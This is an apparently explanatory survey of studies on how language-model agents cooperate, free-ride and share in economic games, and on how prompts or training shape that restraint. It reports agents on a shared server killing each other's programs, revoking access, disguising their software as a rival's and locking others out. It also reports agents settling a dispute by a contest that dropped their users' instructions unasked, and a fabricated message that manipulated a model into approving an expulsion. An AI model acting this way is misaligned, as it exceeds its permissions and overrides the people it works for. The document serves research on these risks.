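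The same study tests two models with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates differed by half a percentage point. These comparisons are more informative than those between GPT-4o and o1, and they suggest that reasoning by itself makes little difference to cooperation in these models.

The differences between large and small models are less reliable. The largest models played only against scripted opponents, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played against each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and about 5% of the time after its opponent defected, so its average cooperation rate depends heavily on which opponents it played.

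Reasoning may have lowered contributions so much in 2025 because it made models better at calculating their payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three older models with three newer reasoning models. They checked the models' understanding with a harmony game, in which each player earns the most by cooperating, whatever the other does. The newer models almost always cooperated, while the older ones did not do so reliably. Some of the older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from misunderstanding the payoffs. But better calculation doesn't explain why groups of o1 agents kept free-riding over ten rounds, even though they earned much less than they could have.

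A second possible explanation is training. Reasoning models are trained extensively on mathematics and programming problems with a single correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. A habit learned in training would persist with reasoning switched off, which fits the finding that switching it off made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Haiku 4.5. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on earlier models' written reasoning, so that even models that answer directly have learned to defect. However, GPT-4o contributed less when it reasoned step by step, without any new training.

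Models may also treat the task as a test of game theory. In the study with sanctions, the prompt began by telling the model that it was in a public goods game. Agents in groups whose contributions collapsed mentioned equilibrium strategies 32 percentage points more often than agents in groups that became more cooperative. But some models bargain even without a textbook game. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the task involved no market and agents could help one another without giving anything up, yet OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning.

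To separate these explanations, researchers could disguise the game as an ordinary job and test the same model with reasoning on and off, in each case with and without an instruction to maximize its own payoff. None of these studies combines all three changes.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know which rules would lead selfish agents to cooperate. They used four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

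The fourth was the traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Each player therefore wants to slightly undercut the other, and if both reason this way, they end up at $2.

The researchers then changed the rules in several ways, which the prisoner's dilemma illustrates.

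- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. Two players who cooperate until somebody defects can expect 10 points each. A player who defects at once gets 3 points and then 1 point per round, for an expected total of 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. In a longer version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
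- **Mediation.** Each player may let a mediator choose for it. A good mediator cooperates if both players have delegated and defects if only one has. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 points for delegating and at most 1 for acting alone.
- **Contracts.** The players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns only 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating.

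The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table shows the average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the first column all six models are equally common, while the second column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rule | Six models equally common | After selection |
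|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, shorter history | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, a rational group could sustain full cooperation under each of these rules. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best in mixed groups of models, and reputation helped little. Under reputation, models cooperated most with partners that had no history, less with those that had just cooperated, and least with those that had just defected, against whom they defected at least 80% of the time. Giving the models more information about the past made the results slightly worse.

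Selection helped cooperation because models that defected where cooperation was rewarded earned less and became rare. A later experiment with a shared target shows that selection does not always favour cooperative models. Kindness could also lower a model's score. With contracts, Claude scored 0.56 on average, while Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14. Gemini's score was possible because payments can raise one player above the cooperative payoff. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice to the models that occasionally defected.

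### Cooperation as strategy, restraint or habit

An agent that cooperates because it will earn more isn't showing self-restraint. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a purely selfish agent accepts 2 points now instead of 3 so that it can expect 10 points instead of 7. Most of the written justifications in *CoopEval* cited the agent's own payoff. The results show that the models can recognize when cooperation benefits them, which is useful to their principals, but not what the models would do if free-riding gave them a higher payoff.

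The last round of a game with a known end is a better test than earlier rounds of whether a model cooperates for its own sake, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people. The researchers interpret this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledge that the model may just not be inclined to think through what the end of the game implies. De Melo and colleagues also found that some newer models kept cooperating in the last round while others systematically defected.

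Even cooperation in the last round may be just a habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which contributing sometimes only wastes units. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. Contributions are not returned. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

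If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 unless the disaster happens. That average is 36 units at a 10% risk, so the group should ignore the target, but only 4 at a 90% risk, so the group should reach it. At zero risk, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed at zero risk. The researchers then removed words such as "disaster" from the prompt, and in a further version added that only the player's own final payment mattered. The table shows each model's average contribution in units.

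| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, own payment stated | 10% risk, own payment stated | 90% risk, own payment stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The contributions at zero risk aren't generous, because nobody receives them. They are consistent with a default of paying an equal share of any stated target, which resembles the even splits that many models choose in dictator games. One sentence about the goal removed this default at zero risk for Haiku and Gemini. With that sentence included, only Luna paid much less at low risk than at high risk, although a player who strongly dislikes risk could reasonably pay 20 units in both cases.

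Under the original prompt, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly identified the more profitable strategy when asked directly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed nearly the same. Better calculation therefore doesn't always make a model less generous, or even less wasteful.

Most of the models free-rode on a generous partner. Grok contributed far more than its share and often kept contributing after the pool had reached its target. Luna's average contribution fell to 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok, and Gemini's and Haiku's averages also fell below 20. This kind of free-riding does little harm because the group still reaches its target.

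One agent's small shortfall can make a whole group miss its target. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Within any group, a player who contributes less ends up with more, so when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of six agents, it favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups in that population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

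### Payoff size and language

Cooperation rates also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied all the penalties in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Each agent was instructed to minimize its own total penalty, and the best choice for doing so is the same at every scale. Grok 4.20's cooperation nevertheless ranged from 27% to 91%, and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied the least, from 37% to 45%. The same change in scale often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, so an average over all five hides most of the effect.

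Each prompt also described the agent as either cooperative or selfish. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. The study doesn't identify the cause. Since the game's story is a criminal interrogation, some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police.

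The effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. However, the prompts differed in more than language, because the Arabic and Chinese versions described the payoffs as penalties but told the agent to maximize a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found a language effect in a three-player public goods game. Contributions started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over ten rounds, often more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

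Human contributions usually fall over repeated rounds too. Bin Tareaf ran ten-round public goods games with small open-weight models. Eight of eleven began close to the human level of about half the endowment, but none matched the human level at the end. A single round is therefore a poor guide to how a group of agents will use a shared resource over time.

### When the players start unequal

In all of the games above with a shared pot or pool, the players start with the same resources and choices. These games measure how an agent responds to temptation, but they provide little evidence of how it behaves when it has an advantage over the other players.

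Suppose one of the four players has 250 points and the other three have 50 each, with the same doubling pot. If everyone contributes everything, all four end with 200, so the rich player loses 50 points. If only the poor players contribute everything, the rich player ends with 325 and the others with 75 each. Any contribution the rich player adds to theirs reduces its final total by half the amount contributed.

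This makes it possible to distinguish strategic contributions from restraint. A selfish rich player may contribute up to 150 points to keep the others contributing, but no more, because at 150 it ends up with the same 250 points it would have had without a pot. A contribution above 150 is therefore good evidence of restraint, provided the agent understands the payoffs and isn't following a habit.

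*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a human experiment in which unequal endowments made rich players contribute less and had no effect on poorer ones. It tests for the same pattern in language models using one-round games in which three players had $20, $50 and $80. Only ten of its 25 games had unequal endowments, so it records just ten decisions by a rich player among poorer ones.

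*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) used a larger set of models and a different task, in which agents hand out points and can favour their own group. Three groups of four agents started with about 100, 50 and 5 points per agent, and all agents could see each other's wealth. Rich agents kept more for themselves than poor agents did, but they also favoured their own group less. For 11 of 15 models, the poor group gained more wealth over ten rounds than the rich one. When the researchers hid the wealth figures, the differences between rich and poor agents disappeared. An agent has to know that others are poorer to hold back out of concern for them, but showing it the figures may also prompt it to redistribute when it otherwise wouldn't.

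An agent's advantage can also be power rather than points. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), five agents receive 20 tokens each, and their shared pot grows by a factor of 1.6. One agent, the manager, sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager also has 10 tokens to spend on punishment, each of which takes three tokens from a worker, so it can destroy up to 30 tokens, more than the 20 a worker starts with.

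Ignoring those budgets, if the four workers contribute everything and the manager contributes nothing, the manager ends with 45.6 tokens and each worker with 25.6. If the manager also contributes everything, all five end with 32, so the manager gives up 13.6 tokens by following the rule it can enforce on the others. Because the game also includes a form of democratic governance, researchers would have to check whether a manager that contributes is showing self-restraint or only protecting its position.

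## Agents that can exclude or disable others

An agent with administrator rights on a shared computer can decide whether other agents take part at all, while an agent that controls a split decides only how much they get. If the administrator deletes the only copy of a rival's work, it can't give it back, whereas a player who keeps 80 of 100 points in a dictator game can be more generous in the next round. A rival without access also can't refuse a deal, retaliate or report what happened. An agent that can prevent these responses has little reason to hold back except concern for others or respect for the rules.

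Fear of retaliation usually restrains an agent, but it can lead the agent to attack when whoever strikes first wins. Suppose a truce is worth 80 points to an agent, locking its rival out is worth 70, and losing its own access is worth zero. If the agent thinks the rival will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − *p*), so striking is better when *p* is above 1/8. An agent that prefers peace may therefore attack because it overestimates the chance that its rival will strike.

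### Three agents on one server

Something like this happened among the three agents from the first section that had to rewrite the same backend in different programming languages. Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. The agents were copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. At first, none knew about the others. They had administrator rights, and each run lasted up to four hours.

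Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, when they were only following instructions of their own. The agents shut down one another's programs, took away one another's access, and disguised some of their own software as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- **Force.** One agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
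- **Passivity.** All but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce.** All three agreed on a solution, such as standing down.
- **Unsettled.** The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A blog post by the company Hyrax reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force, but Anthropic's own text does not give these figures.

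These categories describe how an episode ended, so they can leave out what happened earlier. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic counts these as truces, although for a while the other agents depended entirely on that agent's goodwill. In its written reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent called removing the others' access "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

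The categories also describe groups, not individual agents, and one agent is enough to end an episode by force. If each of three agents independently had a 26% chance of doing so, about 60% of episodes would end that way. The real agents reacted to one another, so this isn't an estimate of how often each used force, but it shows that most episodes can end by force even when most agents don't use it.

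The agents' passivity may be the best evidence of self-restraint here, if those that refused to escalate still had the means to win. But an agent may also give up because it sees no way to finish its task. All 120 episodes repeat the same conflict between copies of the same model, so they provide little evidence about other conflicts or about agents from different developers.

### Stopping, telling the others, asking a human

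When a situation is ambiguous, Anthropic wants agents to have the judgment to stop and defer to a human, or to resolve the conflict another way. In many of the successful episodes, the agents eventually removed their hostile software, apologized, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

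An agent that finds its work overwritten would do better to pause before any hostile act, tell the other agents what its instructions are, and ask the people who gave the conflicting instructions which should prevail. Pausing delays its principal's work but leaves the decision to those people. Locking the other agents out would deny their principals a say in it.

However, if two agents pause and the third continues, the third gets its way, as in the episodes that ended in passivity. Good behaviour by individual agents therefore works better if the server's operator limits what any one of them can do, for instance by preventing agents from changing each other's access. The operator also has to make sure somebody answers when an agent asks for help.

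An agreement among agents does not replace asking their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the backend run fastest. The agent using Rust, a language known for its speed, reasoned that Rust would probably win and that the proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favoured it. The other two agents lost and gave up their users' instructions. The contest was peaceful, and a speed test may be a sensible way to choose a language, but nobody had asked those users whether they would accept the result.

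Researchers measuring restraint in such conflicts should record each agent's first response as well as the final outcome. They could note whether the agent contacted a human before interfering with another agent, whether anyone could undo its actions, and whether the principals had approved the settlement.

### Voting on who has to leave

A human could have settled the server conflict by picking a language. A good solution is harder to find when a group doesn't have enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies this kind of shortage with a version of GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery.

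Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish per round from its catch or savings, and drops out permanently if it falls short. The fish left in the lake double after every round, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can take half of a full lake each time without depleting it. With a capacity of 100, that is 50 fish, more than the 35 the group needs. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 and the group can take only 28 fish per round without depleting the lake, enough for four agents but not five.

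The agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters its immediate effects, and a majority decides.

In the harshest version, the agents proposed 147 laws that could expel someone and passed five. Only one of 40 groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Rejecting an expulsion isn't clear evidence of kindness, because many proposals went further than a full lake required. It could have supported four agents, but 91 of the 118 proposals that showed who would have to leave would have expelled at least two at once. Agents rarely voted for these laws, whether they would have to leave (6%) or could stay (18%).

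The agents were also much less willing to accept a law once it affected them. Nearly all the expulsion laws described a rule instead of naming an agent, so the agent proposing a law learned whom it would expel only when the software tested it. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they expelled another agent and 3% when they expelled Qwen itself.

In another condition, one agent could pass laws without a vote, and the software prevented any law from expelling that agent. About 24% of its laws could expel someone, compared with 23% of proposals under majority rule, so having sole power evidently didn't make agents more or less willing to propose expulsions. But all 32 of the sole lawmakers' laws that could expel someone took effect, because nobody could vote them down.

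### The frozen ballot

Many things change at once in a running simulation, so Rehm also used a method he calls the frozen ballot. He wrote one law that permanently expels one named agent and presented it to each model in a single prompt, without any earlier rounds. He kept the law's author, its code and the answer format the same, and varied how scarce fish were, whether the law expelled the voter or a peer, and which short note, if any, appeared at the top of the prompt.

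The experiment produced 5,760 ballots, covering eight models, two reasoning modes, three levels of scarcity, two possible targets and 12 conditions (no note or one of 11), with five repetitions of each combination. Only the note differed between conditions, so a difference in votes between two conditions shows the effect of the note. The table gives the percentage of ballots in favour of expulsion.

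| Note in the prompt | Expelling a peer | Expelling itself | Expelling itself, harshest scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 15.0 | 33.8 |
| Communal duty | 56.2 | 51.2 | 91.2 |
| Self-interest | 62.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Expelled agent will not survive long | 39.6 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Due process required | 22.5 | 5.0 | 13.8 |

The communal-duty note raised willingness to leave by about 36 percentage points and willingness to expel a peer by only 6. The self-interest note cut willingness to leave by 14 points and raised willingness to expel a peer by 13. Whether a model would give up its own place therefore depended largely on a single short note, which makes the choice hard to attribute to a stable trait of the model.

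Rehm treats the effect of the communal-duty note as an upper bound because, besides appealing to duty, the note called the willingness to pass such laws a virtue and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded through the group's survival. A model that voted to leave may have been following the note's advice, as with the obedience described in the first section. However, the note also praised laws that make a fellow agent leave, and this had little effect.

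The due-process note permitted expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions, so a model that followed the note would always have voted against it. Support for expelling a peer fell by 28 points, but nearly a quarter of the ballots still favoured it. A written rule reduces abuse of this power but doesn't prevent it. Since the laws are computer programs, the software that tests them could block any expulsion that lacks the required evidence.

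Asking models about their moral concerns would not have predicted their votes. In every condition, more than 90% of ballots reported an ethical concern, including most ballots in favour of expulsion. Among the five models that allowed an exact comparison, reasoning at length changed 155 votes on the voter's own expulsion from no to yes and 44 from yes to no, so it did not simply make the models more selfish. On the expulsion of a peer, it changed 97 votes from no to yes and 80 from yes to no.

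### Rare sabotage and costly donations

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents had a direct way to harm others but hardly used it. The five agents, which run on small open-weight models, spend energy whenever they generate text and earn it by answering exam questions, called jobs. An agent that runs out of energy becomes inactive until another agent donates some. Three agents use models with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and two use larger models with 8 and 9 billion.

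The energy a model uses to generate text is 0.015 × the number of tokens (pieces of words) × the square root of the model's size in billions of parameters. For 1,000 tokens, the smaller models use 30 units and the largest uses 45. The larger models also wrote more, so they ran out of energy much sooner. A small model therefore has the greatest advantage in this simulation.

In each of 30 rounds, an agent could attempt a job for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 units, donate energy, or do nothing. In one experiment, it could also spend 10 units to sabotage a job, so that anyone who attempted it received no reward. Agents sabotaged jobs four times across all the runs, and in each case the agent was the 8-billion-parameter model, instructed to maximize its own energy.

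This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage was a poor choice even for a selfish agent. It used up the agent's turn, so the agent gave up any energy it could have earned from a job. It also targeted a job rather than a rival, so the agent had to guess which of 12 jobs a rival would choose. Even a correct guess brought the saboteur no energy, so an agent told to maximize its own energy had little reason to reduce a rival's.

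A better test would let an agent disable a rival without losing its turn and then take over the rival's jobs. If the agent declined even though the rival could not retaliate, that would be evidence of self-restraint. In the existing simulation, Hansen and colleagues found subtler signs of selfishness. Agents with competitive instructions more often recommended the same job to several others, who would have to split the reward, and sometimes asked rivals for donations.

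Donations depended heavily on the instructions. In the standard version, agents told to maximize their own energy never donated. When agents were told to maximize the group's total energy, one small agent spent 29% of its turns donating, and the other two spent 3% and 9%. Most donations went to the two larger models, which stayed active longer as a result. But the most generous agent ran out of energy in two of five runs, which it never did under competitive instructions.

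These sacrifices probably did not serve the group's goal. The larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for every unit they spent, so on average each donated unit they used lowered the group's total. The donors may have misjudged how much the others would earn or valued keeping them active for its own sake. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy or donated, so the agents used donations to rescue others rather than to even out wealth. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had five runs.

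### Should an agent give up its own place?

There is a good argument for leaving when a group cannot support everyone, because if the lake feeds four agents and five stay, all may starve. In one of Rehm's simulations, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed a law that expelled four of the five agents, including itself. Three of the four to be expelled voted for it. Of the 40 groups in the harshest version's standard set-up (majority voting, no extended reasoning and no shared reserve), theirs was the only one that got through all 12 rounds without starvation. The communal-duty note changed almost nothing when fish were plentiful, so the models also took some account of whether a sacrifice would help.

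An agent deciding whether to expel another relies on information that other agents can falsify. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion when there was enough fish for everyone. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that the lake could no longer support the group, and that the agent being expelled had consented and would receive support afterwards. Qwen approved the expulsion on 37 of 40 ballots with this message, compared with 3 of 40 with a neutral one. Rehm tested only this model and tailored the message to it, so other models may be harder to fool.

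An agent may even vote for its own expulsion without being willing to leave. Rehm had models vote on a law from one of the simulations. The law expels any agent that cannot meet its needs once fish stocks fall to a certain level. When that level was high enough to trigger the expulsion immediately, the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and models approved their own expulsion 3% of the time. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, the ballot named nobody, and models approved the law 55% of the time. Voters could still read in the text that the law could expel members, and most mentioned this in their reasons. A rival could exploit this by proposing a rule that will expel a particular agent later.

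If agents that put the group first leave whenever resources run short, those that put themselves first could be left with the resources. Guilt-averse agents' restraint similarly benefits selfish neighbours, but an expelled agent cannot change its mind and start defending its share.

When an agent acting for a principal leaves a shared server, its user's work also stops, just as two users lost their projects in the speed contest. The agent can offer to leave, but its principal or the system's operator should check whether resources are scarce and confirm the decision. An agent should, however, accept a shutdown from a person with the authority to order it, because human control of AI systems depends on this and refusing would be dangerous. The laws in Rehm's experiment came from other agents, so a model's willingness to accept them doesn't show how it would respond to its operator.

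When Rehm gave groups in the harshest version a shared reserve of 100 units, the proportion of proposals that could expel someone fell from 23% to 6%. Ten of the 40 groups kept all five members to the end by dividing up the reserve, which no group had managed without it.

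## Prompting and training language models to hold back

A short note about communal duty made the models in Rehm's experiment far more willing to give up their own place. A developer who wants an agent to hold back could therefore ask it to in the system prompt. Alternatively, the developer could train the model to hold back without being asked. Training changes the model itself, so its effects are harder to remove than a line in a prompt, but they are harder to predict.

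### Describing a character

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) tested prompts that describe a person for the model to play. Ten models each played 10,000 dictator games, and for every game the model was given a randomly drawn identity with nine details, such as age, income and occupation, and one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Ma also varied the sum of money, how well the two players knew each other, and whether the dictator could take money from the recipient as well as give it.

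The identities had no consistent effect. A higher household income raised gifts in four models, lowered them in one and made no clear difference in five. The situation mattered more, as eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger if the players would meet after the game, and seven gave less if they could also take. Most gifts were either nothing or half, so an identity could do little except switch a model between those two amounts. Some models also made arithmetic errors, and only 5% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B added up, compared with 96% for Llama 3.1 70B.

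Prompts work much better when they describe how selfish the character is. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, wrote five descriptions based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. Level 1 includes "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", while level 5 begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". Seventeen open-weight models then played an ultimatum game in which the proposer could either split €40 evenly or keep €32 and offer the responder €8. As responders, the models were always offered €8.

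| Level of selfishness | Even splits offered | Uneven splits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 5 (highest) | 17% | 75% |

Responders accepted the uneven split about 80% of the time overall, so it earned a proposer 0.8 × 32 = €25.60 on average, compared with €20 for an even split. A model that offered the even split at level 1 gave up more than €5 on average because its prompt described a fair character. People whose personality the psychologists had measured with a questionnaire showed a similar but weaker pattern as proposers, with their even splits falling from 90% to 34%.

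The description had little consistent effect on responders' choices, although it changed the reasons they gave. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations at level 1 and 9% at level 5, and the shift occurred in both roles. An agent's explanations can therefore match its assigned character even when its decisions do not. Across models, the correlation between level and fair offers ranged from −0.04 (almost none) to −0.87.

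Some evidence suggests that models are poor at acting immorally. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tests models on characters ranging from moral paragons to villains and reports that they fail to play villains. But a model can make a selfish choice, such as taking €32 instead of €20, without being able to play a villain convincingly.

### Assigning a belief about sharing

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games in which the players divided $10. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds. The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also varied how the models reasoned before acting. Some answered directly, some reasoned step by step, and others considered their own beliefs and wishes, those of the other player, or both.

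The six models nearly always adopted the strategy that fitted their assigned belief. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers chose a fair one in 848 of 900. Two fair players always reached agreement. But greedy proposers got 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% the researchers had expected of a greedy person.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that post-training has made the models too cooperative to be fully greedy. But they did not test models from before post-training. A proposer may also lower its demand after a refusal only to avoid ending up with nothing. The 70% figure is the researchers' own estimate.

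Having models think about the other player's mind made less difference than the paper's title suggests. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it brought opening proposals 0.16 closer to the expected split on the researchers' scale, while answering without any reasoning brought them 0.14 closer. Greedy proposers were 0.62 further from their expected split than fair ones were from theirs. After the researchers accounted for many games coming from the same model, most effects of the assigned beliefs remained, but few effects of the reasoning methods did. Changing the prompt template made no significant difference.

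### Giving a rule or a viewpoint

A description such as "fair" doesn't specify what the model should do. Ferraz and colleagues gave five of their models a more explicit prompt that spelled out what each level of selfishness meant for the payoffs in each role. Proposers then followed their level somewhat more closely. Among responders, the new wording reversed the correlation between selfishness and accepting the uneven split, from −0.29 to +0.46. Developers should therefore test a prompt separately in every role the agent may have.

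An appeal to morality may not be enough when it conflicts with a model's payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to behave morally, particularly when moral behavior lowered their payoff. A numerical rule, such as "never keep more than 60% when the other side cannot refuse", leaves less room for interpretation, and software can check whether the agent has followed it.

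A prompt can also change the viewpoint from which the model chooses. The developer might write, "Decide how to divide the money before you learn whether you will be the dictator or the recipient. Each is equally likely." The philosopher John Rawls made this idea famous as the veil of ignorance. It gives even a self-interested agent a reason to care about what the recipient gets, because the agent might be the recipient.

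However, a selfish agent prefers an even split only if it dislikes risk. Its attitude to risk matters even more when the players differ in productivity. Suppose again that player A earns 3 points per unit of a resource and player B earns 1, and that the agent has an equal chance of being either. To get the highest average, it should give A all 100 units. If it values points by their logarithm, it should give each player 50. If it cares only about the worst case, it should give A 25 and B 75. These are the same three divisions that followed from the rival standards of fairness in the first section, but under this prompt the choice between them depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

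The rest of the prompt may also reveal that the uncertainty is imaginary, by making the model the dictator. To test whether the model reasons from the stated odds, researchers could tell it that it has a 90% chance of being the dictator. A selfish, risk-neutral agent should then keep everything, because it would expect $90 out of $100. If the model still gives half, it is probably following a habit or a sense of fairness rather than the odds. The prompt also offers no protection against a greedy opponent, because it doesn't mention how the opponent behaves.

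### Training on a moral reward

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to change the model itself. Suppose the model trains on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In each round, the model reads the rules and the previous moves, then names an action. As in other reward shaping, a program adds a moral reward to the model's payoff, and training makes actions with a high total more likely.

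The moral reward can depend on the action or on its consequences. A reward based on actions might subtract 3 points whenever the model defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. If the partner cooperates again, defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 point and cooperating earns 3. Defecting against a partner that has just defected carries no penalty, so the model can still defend itself.

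A reward based on consequences might be the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then raises the sum by 2 points whatever the partner does, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. A model trained only on this sum learns to cooperate even with a partner that always defects, so the model gets 0 points in every round while the partner gets 4.

Neither of these rewards would teach a dictator to share. The penalty is for betraying a partner, but the recipient in a dictator game hasn't made any move that the dictator could betray. The sum is the same however the dictator divides $100. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise that combines an agent's own payoff with a collective one. If the collective payoff is the total, this compromise makes a dictator keep everything, because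 a gift lowers its own payoff without changing the total. A developer who wants a dictator to share needs a reward that depends on how the money is divided, such as a guilt penalty.

A model can also learn from examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for two imaginary players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves after the other, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce them. One player was purely selfish. The other, called *homo moralis*, also gives weight to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. Its utility is

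*U* = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if everyone did the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, where both players move at once, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 point whatever the partner does. Universal cooperation is worth 2 points more to the player than universal defection. The player therefore cooperates if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, or κ is above 1/3. Such a player would cooperate even with a partner it knew would defect, because its choice doesn't depend on what it expects the partner to do.

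It is harder to establish how far such training carries over to new situations. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason according to a chosen ethical theory, then tested them on moral dilemmas outside the training data. After training on deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, a model's score for following that theory rose by 0.45, to 0.657. Its scores for utilitarianism and virtue ethics fell to 0.265 and 0.079. The same method worked for utilitarianism but not well for virtue ethics. These results show that models can apply a moral theory they were trained on to new dilemmas, but answering the dilemmas doesn't require a model to give up any payoff of its own.

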